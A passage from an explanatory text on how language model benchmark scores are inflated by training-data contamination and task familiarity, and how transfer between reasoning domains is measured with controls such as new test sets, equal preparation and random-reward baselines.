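If a search can't establish that the old items don't overlap with the training data, a tester can write new ones of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their writers looked at three GSM8K problems and, without help from language models, wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people checked the problems and solved them independently. From 2,108 drafts, Zhang and colleagues kept 1,205 problems, which they called GSM1k.

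A lower score on the new test would be weak evidence of overlap with the training data if the new test were harder than the old one, GSM8K, so three checks compared their difficulty. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

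Some newer models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points. The drop appeared at almost every model size in the Phi and Mistral families, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think this was because strong models had learned to do the arithmetic, not because their developers had cleaned the training data better. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the affected models had learned more than the answers, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

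The small drop among the top models shows that they didn't depend on having memorised GSM8K. It doesn't show how well they could solve other types of problem, because practice on thousands of school word problems will improve a model's scores on both tests.

Another approach is to use questions that appeared after the model's training ended. Yang and colleagues recommend fresh, one-time examinations, such as the rounds of a programming contest. The tester can then rule out copying without access to the training data, but must know when training ended, including any later updates, and each test can be used only for a short time. Contests also vary in difficulty from year to year, so a fall in a model's score means little without the scores of human contestants. More importantly, people who write new contest problems reuse old ideas, so a problem from last week may have a semantic duplicate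 from ten years ago. Questions whose answers nobody had found before, such as the proof of an open conjecture, avoid this problem, but they are rare.

Keeping a test private prevents it from spreading across the web. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k but promised to publish it by June 2025, which would let others check it for errors. But to test closed models, they had to send the questions to the developers' servers. They believed developers don't usually train on such data, and as a precaution they set aside a few extra problems that they never sent.

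A private test can also leak through its scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated querying of the same held-out set as one way information about a test reaches a model. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of a model on a private test of 100 questions, and each version would get 70 per cent of such questions right in the long run. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the highest of the twenty scores will be nearly 79 on average, though the version that gets it is no better than the others. The organiser can limit this by restricting the number of attempts and testing the chosen version on a new set of questions.

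### Duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, a language model, together with its training data, which let Spiesberger and colleagues measure contamination directly. In a study published in February 2026 and revised that November, they computed embeddings for a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining text and for all the data from the later stages of training. They compared each test item with about 350 million texts and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge close matches.

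A search of Olmo's training data found semantic duplicates for 100 per cent of the items in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. The Olmo team had tried hard to filter out duplicates, but standard filters miss those that share little wording with the test item. The true figure for CodeForces is probably higher, since the search covered only 1 per cent of the pretraining text. The reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, which a word-for-word search would have caught.

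Many of the semantic duplicates look much less alike than the two versions of Janet's ducks. This pair is from MBPP.

| | Test item | Training item |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | In a string of 0s and 1s, find the stretch where the 0s outnumber the 1s by the most, and give the difference | In a list of whole numbers, find the stretch with the largest sum, and give the sum |
| Solution | Count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, keep a running total that restarts when it falls below zero, and report the highest total | Keep a running total that restarts when starting afresh would give more, and report the highest total |

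In the string 1001000, the stretch with the largest surplus of 0s over 1s is everything after the first digit. It has five 0s and one 1, so the surplus is 4. A program that finds the largest sum of any stretch of numbers will give the same answer once somebody has replaced each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1.

In 63 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 per cent of a sample of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same method. Only 10 and 19 per cent, respectively, were ordinary paraphrases. This makes the headline figures harder to interpret. Gick and Holyoak's fortress and tumour problems also share a method, yet most students missed the connection without a hint. Many psychologists would call it transfer if a model made that kind of connection unaided. The 76 per cent therefore measures how much relevant material the training data contained, not how much the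 model memorised or used.

### What training on duplicates does to scores

To find out whether duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half, the "seen" items, then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark from a similar domain. If scores improve only on the seen half, the model has memorised items. If scores also improve on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalisation.

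The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries kept the solution but had a newly written story and new facts about the innocent suspect. The ZebraLogic duplicates were paraphrases, and the MBPP duplicates were reworded tasks with new solutions.

| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuned on | Before | After: seen half | After: unseen half | Control: before → after |
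|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (True Detective) | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | 66.0 | – | 68.6 | 28.3 → 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | 36.9 | – | 22.9 | – |
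| MBPP (HumanEval) | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | 46.4 | – | 48.8 | 55.3 → 53.1 |

MuSR fits the pattern best. The model gained about 22 points both on mysteries it had trained on and on those it hadn't, but nothing on True Detective, another set of detective stories. On ZebraLogic the duplicates hardly helped, perhaps because Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the puzzles. Training on the MBPP duplicates also raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, which is broader transfer than shallow generalisation would produce. The new solutions came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a comment explaining each line, so Olmo 3 may have learned something about programming from them. Texts that were similar to the test items but not duplicates produced no clear gain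 on any benchmark, and they lowered the score on ZebraLogic.

These experiments used far more duplicates than training data normally contains, so Spiesberger and colleagues tried to reproduce a natural rate. Among the 0.1 per cent of training examples that best matched an MBPP item, about 40 per cent were duplicates, which is roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through this mixture, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *unseen* mysteries than they did after ten passes through clean data.

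| Model | Unseen items: clean data | Unseen items: with duplicates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

This duplication rate occurs naturally for one easy, heavily copied benchmark, but Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's later training data. They duplicated 125 items at once, so murder mysteries made up 5 per cent of the training mixture. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

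The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. The flat scores on the two control benchmarks are also only weak evidence that nothing carried over. Olmo 3 scored near chance on True Detective, where a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which have little in common with logic puzzles.

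The gain on unseen items may have come from practice on the same type of puzzle, since the duplicates matched only the other half of the test. Each mystery has two suspects, and Olmo 3 began the natural-rate experiment at about 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, so the duplicates may have taught it how to do the task at all. To find out whether duplication itself matters for unseen items, a researcher could train another copy of the model on fresh mysteries that duplicate nothing in the test. If the gain were the same, it would have come from practice, and searching for duplicates could not remove that effect.

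### Training on the test task

Developers often give their models this kind of practice deliberately. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call it training on the test task and regard it as legitimate or at least unavoidable. A developer may add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text, or try several mixtures of data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and filters them by rank. None of these methods requires test items in the training data.

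To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K. Newer models usually have more computing power behind them, so they fitted the equation

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is its pretraining compute, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and *r* is the accuracy of a guess. *N* is 1 for a model trained after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for an older one. θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

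They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

A further experiment makes it unlikely that memorised answers explained the newer models' original lead. Two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, are normally scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, the newer models had a large lead. They were better at multiple choice, a common element of tests in that format.

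Preparing models equally also changes their ranking. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the largest move was 16. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and eventually everyone did it.

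Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after equal preparation. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average ranked about 76 per cent of model pairs in the same order before and 88 per cent after. Much of the earlier disagreement probably arose because developers had prepared for different tests.

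The method depends on finding suitable practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on four sets of reasoning examples, and its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points. They propose using the benchmark's own questions instead. The model first practises on one question with a known answer, then on the rest without answers, where the procedure rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. To check that this wasn't just overfitting to the test, they trained models on half of a benchmark and obtained almost the same scores on the other half.

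Several fine-tuned mathematics models had led their common base model by an average of 27 points, but with this preparation the lead nearly vanished. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. That is plausible, but equal scores after equal practice don't prove it, because the practice may have taught the base model the same reasoning the others had learned earlier.

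Equal preparation might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a benchmark as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, because some developer always has a reason to change its strategy. If the organiser tunes every model before the test, under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. This is hard in practice because the organiser has to be able to train every model.

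An equalised score shows how good a model could become at a task after preparation. A buyer who plans to use the model as it comes needs the raw score instead.

### Splitting a gain into its parts

The natural-rate experiment lets us estimate how much of a higher score comes from memorised items, how much from shallow generalisation, and how much from neither. These are the figures for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

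| | Seen half | Unseen half | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 55.4 | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| After clean data | 60.4 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| After data with semantic duplicates | 73.6 | 68.9 | 71.25 |
| After data with exact copies | 99.2 | 65.6 | 82.4 |

If *S* is the extra gain on seen items compared with clean training, *U* is the extra gain on unseen items, *f* is the share of the benchmark that the training data duplicated, and *R* is the gain from clean training, then

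total gain = *R* + *U* + *f* × (*S* − *U*)

The total gain is *R* + *U* + *f*(*S* − *U*), where *R* is the remainder, *U* is shallow generalisation and the last term is memorisation. For semantic duplicates, *R* = 59.7 − 53.3 = 6.4, *U* = 68.9 − 59.0 = 9.9, *S* = 73.6 − 60.4 = 13.2 and *f* = 0.5. Memorisation therefore contributes 0.5 × 3.3 = 1.65 points of a total gain of 17.95. For exact copies, *U* is 6.6 and *S* is 38.8, so memorisation contributes 16.1 points of a total gain of 29.1.

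The calculation assumes that practice helps both halves equally, so that any extra gain on the seen half is memorisation, and that the clean run shows what would have happened without the duplicates. It also treats the whole of *U* as shallow, but this model also improved slightly on True Detective, so some of the 9.9 points may reflect something broader. The 1.65 points for memorisation come from a small difference between two halves of 125 items and may be due to chance. The remainder includes whatever ordinary fine-tuning teaches about following instructions, so it is not a measure of general ability.

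Still, the comparison shows that a parallel test like GSM1k can detect only the memorised part of a gain, because its new items are of the same type as the originals, like the unseen half in this experiment. Such a test would have detected most of the effect of exact copies here and almost none of the effect of semantic duplicates. The small drops that Zhang and colleagues found for the leading models of 2024 are therefore compatible with a good deal of shallow generalisation.

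### Whether wide coverage is enough

People also prepare for examinations with near-copies of the questions, as medical students do when they work through past papers, and this is not considered cheating. A defender of current models can add that if the training data cover nearly every task that people want done, it makes no practical difference whether the model generalises deeply. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably try to include all common tasks in the training data, but they want developers to say so, and they doubt that even excellent coverage is equivalent to handling something new.

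The comparison with students is weaker than it seems, because practice on similar questions raises people's scores more than their ability, as the memory-training studies found. This is why examiners write new exam papers and ask about a wide range of subjects.

The argument from coverage is stronger. It can support one of the three claims of generality, competence in many domains, because that claim doesn't depend on how the system learned. If a company wants short Python functions, and the training data contain an equivalent of every function its programmers will request, the model will meet that need.

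A benchmark score can overstate how well a model will do a company's own tasks. People copy, explain and imitate public test items, so the training data is more likely to contain duplicates of those items than of the company's tasks. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of tasks that have a duplicate in its training data and 60 per cent of those that don't. If every benchmark item has a duplicate but only half of the company's tasks do, the model will score 90 per cent on the benchmark and 75 per cent at work. The company can avoid this problem by testing the model on a random sample of its own tasks. If the model does well on those, the company doesn't need to know where its ability came from.

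The same defence doesn't support a claim of quick learning, because undetected duplicates are experience that the tester hasn't counted. Coverage also can't show that abilities rise and fall together, since developers could produce that pattern by preparing their models for all the popular benchmarks.

### When the training data are closed

Outsiders without access to the training data have to rely on what developers disclose and on how the models behave. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine published accounts of how developers had removed test items from training data, for models from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named matched words or characters. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check on meaning but did not say how it worked. More recent releases often refer to older documents or don't discuss the removal of test items. *Language model developers should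 report train-test overlap* (2024) calls for developers to disclose this information. A useful report would name the method and give separate scores for items with and without a match, since "we removed contaminated data" could describe a search that catches only shared wording.

Without access to the training data, a tester can give the model the first half of a test item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. But a model can sometimes guess a predictable ending, and one that has trained on paraphrases won't reproduce the original. If the developer reveals the probabilities that the model assigns to text, the tester can also check whether they are unusually high for the test items. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GSM8K. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the old problems tended to show a larger drop in score on the new ones, but the rank correlation was only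 0.36. The models that assigned the highest and lowest probabilities were two versions of the same model, and their scores dropped by similar amounts.

The exceptions Zhang and colleagues found also show that having a copy of a test problem in the training data doesn't necessarily inflate a model's score. The published training data for the Llemma models contained a few GSM8K problems, yet these models' accuracy barely dropped on the new problems. Another model's accuracy dropped a lot, although the old problems were not especially predictable to it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had learned the solutions indirectly, through a second model that scored its reasoning during training.

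A tester who can't see the training data can rule out copied answers by writing new, private questions, provided they limit how often anyone can use them. If the developer offers fine-tuning, the tester can also fine-tune competing models on the same practice data before comparing them. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same domain, on which the model scores well above chance. If a new version of a model gains 15 points on a well-known benchmark but only 2 on an equally hard, obscure one, most of the gain is probably specific to the well-known benchmark.

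These methods can produce evidence of contamination, but a clean result can't show that the training data lacked semantic duplicates. Testers of a closed model can report only which kinds of overlap they ruled out. The duplicates found in Olmo 3's training data don't show that it is unusually contaminated. Researchers could find them because its developers published the data, whereas outsiders can't run the same search on the training data of closed models.

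## Training in one domain and testing in another

Researchers who train a model themselves know what they added to it, even if they don't know everything it had seen before. They can run a better-controlled version of the experiment that Thorndike and Woodworth ran on people, because copies of a model, unlike people, are identical before training. The researchers start with copies of a base model, which has had only pretraining. They test each copy on every domain, train it on a single domain, and then test it on every domain again.

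Most recent experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning with an automatic grader. The usual procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16, and makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. The alternative is imitation, or fine-tuning the model on worked solutions, usually from a stronger model.

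### The transfer ratio

A gain of ten points on a target test may be large or small, depending on how much the model could have gained by practising the target itself. The transfer ratio takes this into account:

transfer ratio = gain on the target from training on the source ÷ gain on the target from training on the target

A ratio of 1 means that the source helped as much as direct practice, 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative ratio means that it did harm.

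In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on logic raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 36.4 to 60.6 per cent, a gain of 24.2 points. Training on mathematics raised it by 25.7 points, so the ratio from logic to mathematics is 24.2 ÷ 25.7 = 0.94. In the other direction, mathematics training raised the logic score by 9.0 points and logic training raised it by 76.6, a ratio of 0.12.

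The other ratios follow in the same way.

| Trained on | Tested on mathematics | Tested on science | Tested on logic | Tested on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Science | 0.81 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Logic | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Puzzles | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Distance alone can't explain the results in this table, because the distance between logic and mathematics is the same in both directions. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any further training brought out what it had learned.

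The ratios are less exact than they look. All four copies came from the same model, yet their MATH500 scores at the first training step ranged from 36.4 to 41.8. Using the average starting score of 39.75 for all four lowers the logic-to-mathematics ratio to 0.79. The science ratios are even less reliable. The science test, GPQA, is multiple choice with four options, so guessing should earn about 25 per cent, but the copies started at 8 to 11 per cent, probably because they were not answering in a form the grader could read. Neither mathematics nor logic training ever raised the score to 25 per cent. Counting only the improvement above that level lowers the puzzle-to-science ratio from 0.68 to 0.35.

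### Rewards that teach nothing

Even a reliable ratio near 1 would not prove that the model had learned mathematics from knights and knaves. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. With correct rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points. With rewards assigned at random, it rose by 21.4 points, nearly three-quarters as much. Rewarding incorrect answers added 24.1 points, and rewarding only the layout of the answer added 13.8.

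The explanation in *Spurious Rewards* is that GRPO limits how far one update can change the model, and this limit favours outputs the model already tends to produce. Random rewards can therefore strengthen existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in computer code, even when it can't run the code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that did this rose from about 65 to over 90 per cent, and accuracy rose with it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt, without any training.

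Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination instead. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. It reproduced no problems exactly from a test released after the model. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the switch to memorised answers in particular layers of the network.

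The model had clearly memorised much of the test, but memorisation may not be the whole explanation. Long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and writing code without running it helps little with long arithmetic. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied spurious rewards using training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to a change in how varied the model's outputs are. On all these accounts, most of what the random rewards brought out was already in the model.

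This casts doubt on the ratio of 0.94, since Qwen3-4B-Base comes from the same family of models. Training another copy on the same logic problems with random rewards would help settle this. If that copy gained 20 points on MATH500, rewarding correct answers to the knights and knaves problems would account for only about 4 points of the 24-point gain.

### Controls and their human counterparts

A copy of the model trained with random rewards serves as an active control group, because it goes through the same training without informative rewards. Other controls also have counterparts in research on people.

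| Other reason for a gain, or hidden cost | Control for a model | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Any training would have helped | Train a copy on unrelated data or with random rewards | Active control group |
| The model learned how to present its answers | Give the comparison copy practice in the answer format, or a better prompt | Let both groups practise the test format |
| One run happened to go well | Repeat the training with different random seeds | Test more people |
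| One target test shares something incidental with the source | Use several tests for each target domain | Use several tests of reasoning |
| The gain came at the expense of something else | Test abilities that nobody tried to improve | Check for negative transfer |

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) used most of these controls in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its MATH-500 score rose from 13 per cent to 55 per cent after imitation and 65 per cent after reinforcement learning, but the untrained model had scored so low largely because it didn't follow the answer template. It already followed the template on GSM8K, where it scored 83 per cent before training, 82 per cent after imitation and 88 per cent after reinforcement learning. The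 gain of five or six points on GSM8K is much better evidence of improved reasoning than the 52-point gain on MATH-500.

Zouak and colleagues also checked whether training had weakened other abilities. After imitation training, the model's rate of recognising true theorems fell from 27 per cent to zero, because it had learned to produce a counterexample to any statement. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to 66 per cent when only complete success earned credit, but to 33 per cent when partial success also did. Both versions were about equally good at disproving false statements, so a test in the source domain alone would not have shown the difference.

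They repeated the training with four random seeds, which showed that the collapse was not a fluke. But four seeds of one model are more like one person taught four times than like four people, so it was useful that they found the same collapse in a second model, Google's Gemma-3-4B.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest, as a less demanding minimum standard, that a trained model should beat its well-prompted untrained version.

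### Mathematics as the source

Many researchers have trained models on mathematics in the hope of improving their general reasoning. *Math for AI* traces this hope to neuroscience studies of people, so it is the doctrine of formal discipline applied to AI models.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 open models tuned for reasoning. They found that most of the models that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains. Models trained by reinforcement did better than models trained by imitation. Because the models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by each method. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

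| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved scores in programming and science and did not lower them on the other tests. Imitation lowered scores on some of those tests a lot, though part of the drop must be due to answer format. The imitation-trained model scored 2.3 per cent on HaluEval, where answers are yes or no, and a model that had only become worse at judging would score near 50 per cent.

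Huan and colleagues summarise their results in a Transferability Index. For each test, they divide the gain by the starting score. They then average these relative gains within each group of tests and divide by the average for mathematics. Unlike the transfer ratio, the index compares the gain on the target with the gain on the source, and doesn't require training on the target. For reinforcement learning, the index was 79.6 per cent on the other reasoning tests.

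That figure depends heavily on one starting score. Huan and colleagues measured the base model at 10.7 per cent on ACPBench before training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on problems from the same collection, but measured it at 54.3 per cent before training. The scores after training were almost the same, at 65.4 and 66.1 per cent respectively. Replacing 10.7 with 54.3 in the index, and changing nothing else, lowers it to about 14 per cent. The measured gain in planning was therefore about 55 points or about 12, depending on how the researchers tested the base model, which had not yet been trained to answer questions.

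### Which domains gain from others

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 examples from each domain, and continued each run until the scores levelled off, so that every copy could learn the answer format. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved readily with training in other domains, while scores in logic, simulation and tables hardly improved. Even within mathematics and code, scores improved more on the easier tests than on the hard ones.

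Several teams found similar contrasts after longer training. Two 32B models trained on mathematics scored 0.5 and 1.2 per cent on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A 32B model trained on all six domains scored 45.2 per cent. Training on harder problems in the source domain didn't guarantee wider benefits either. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model mainly on the difficult mathematics problems instead of the full range, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, an easy programming test.

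Like Yang and colleagues, they think reinforcement learning brings out what pretraining has already taught in familiar domains, but has to teach new skills in unfamiliar ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports the claim about familiar domains. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. If this view is right, a high transfer ratio may mainly indicate that the model had little left to learn in the target domain.

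In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), however, mathematics was the hardest of four domains to improve by training on another. The other domains included general reasoning and writing database queries. Training on one domain improved accuracy on another in nine of the twelve pairs. Training on mathematics helped the other domains most, while training on database queries lowered accuracy in mathematics. These figures are guaranteed minimum accuracies, not raw scores, so they are not directly comparable with those from the other studies.

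In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest transfers. They used programs that generate unlimited new problems, which rules out word-for-word copying, and averaged the results of three runs. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and searching, raised its algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent and its geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2 per cent. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 percentage points, although the model made little progress at the games. Training on algebra or games slightly lowered its score on ARC, a set of visual patterns written out as text.

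The geometry score started so close to zero that the model may have been failing at something simple. The gain in algebra from training on games also looks suspicious, because the model learned little about games and so had little to transfer. A control with random rewards would also have been useful. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on their own mathematics tasks, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark and the Llama model gained 1.1. This resembles the spurious-reward experiments, in which Qwen models improved with almost any reward and Llama models mostly did not.

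### The order of training

A gain measured straight after training may not last, because later training can undo it. Yang and colleagues trained copies of a model on two domains in turn. The copy that learned mathematics and then science scored 83.3 per cent on mathematics and 40.8 per cent on science. The copy that learned science first scored 77.8 per cent on mathematics and 25.4 per cent on science, and did worse in both subjects than copies trained on one alone.

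Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average score of 70.0 per cent across the three domains. Starting with science and ending with logic gave 56.3 per cent, and mixing all three throughout gave 71.9 per cent. Psychologists control for such order effects by giving different groups the tasks in different orders, and a tester who trains in stages needs to vary the order too. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that mixed training matched or beat training on single domains, so some of the losses in these experiments may come from teaching one subject at a time.

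### The same problems and two different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, scores rose for one model and fell for the other. The table shows several of them, with two mathematics tests for comparison.

| Test | Qwen: before → after | Gemma: before → after |
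|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

So neither the training data nor success in the source domain is enough to predict transfer. But Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to answer. Gemma also learned little mathematics, so it had little to transfer, and some of its changes in other domains may be noise.

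The results for Qwen don't fully agree with those of Huan and colleagues. Instruction following and the detection of false answers improved slightly in their experiment, but each fell by nearly seven points in this one. Effects of this size evidently depend on details of training or testing that neither team set out to study.

Qwen's AIME 2024 score rose from 33.1 to 46.2 per cent when only 5,000 programming problems were added to its mathematics training data. This suggests that training on code helped with mathematics, though the difference may be due to chance.

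### How a preference for a strategy spreads

Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a mathematical model of why the same training helps on one task and hurts on another. In the model, the system first chooses a strategy, such as simplifying an equation or checking every case, and then carries it out. The choice depends on features of the problem, which are the aspects that the system represents internally.

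Training rewards strategies that work on the training problems, and so makes the system more likely to choose them. Because the same adjustable values govern the choice for every problem, the new preference spreads to other problems with similar features. If *x* is a training problem, *x′* is a target problem and φ lists a problem's features, the overlap is

*c* = (φ(*x′*) · φ(*x*)) ÷ |φ(*x*)|²

With a single training problem, the probability of choosing strategy *z* on the target changes as follows:

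new probability of *z* on *x′* ∝ old probability of *z* on *x′* × (new probability of *z* on *x* ÷ old probability of *z* on *x*)^*c*

With many training problems, one multiplies by such a factor for each of them.

Suppose a system has two strategies, simplifying and checking cases, and is equally likely to use either on the training problem. Training raises the odds of simplifying from 1:1 to 4:1. On a target problem where the odds were 3:7, an overlap of 0.5 multiplies them by the square root of 4, which is 2, making them 6:7. The probability of simplifying on the target therefore rises from 30 to 46 per cent. If the system always carries out its strategy correctly, its accuracy on the target rises from 30 to 46 per cent when only simplifying works there, and falls from 70 to 54 per cent when only checking cases works. If there were no overlap, training would not change the odds or the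 accuracy on the target.

In this account, imitation is riskier than reinforcement because it strengthens only the strategies that the teacher happened to show, rather than every strategy that works on the training problems. The teacher in this experiment was a larger Qwen model. After imitating it, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen got worse on only 10, perhaps because the teacher's strategies were closer to Qwen's own.

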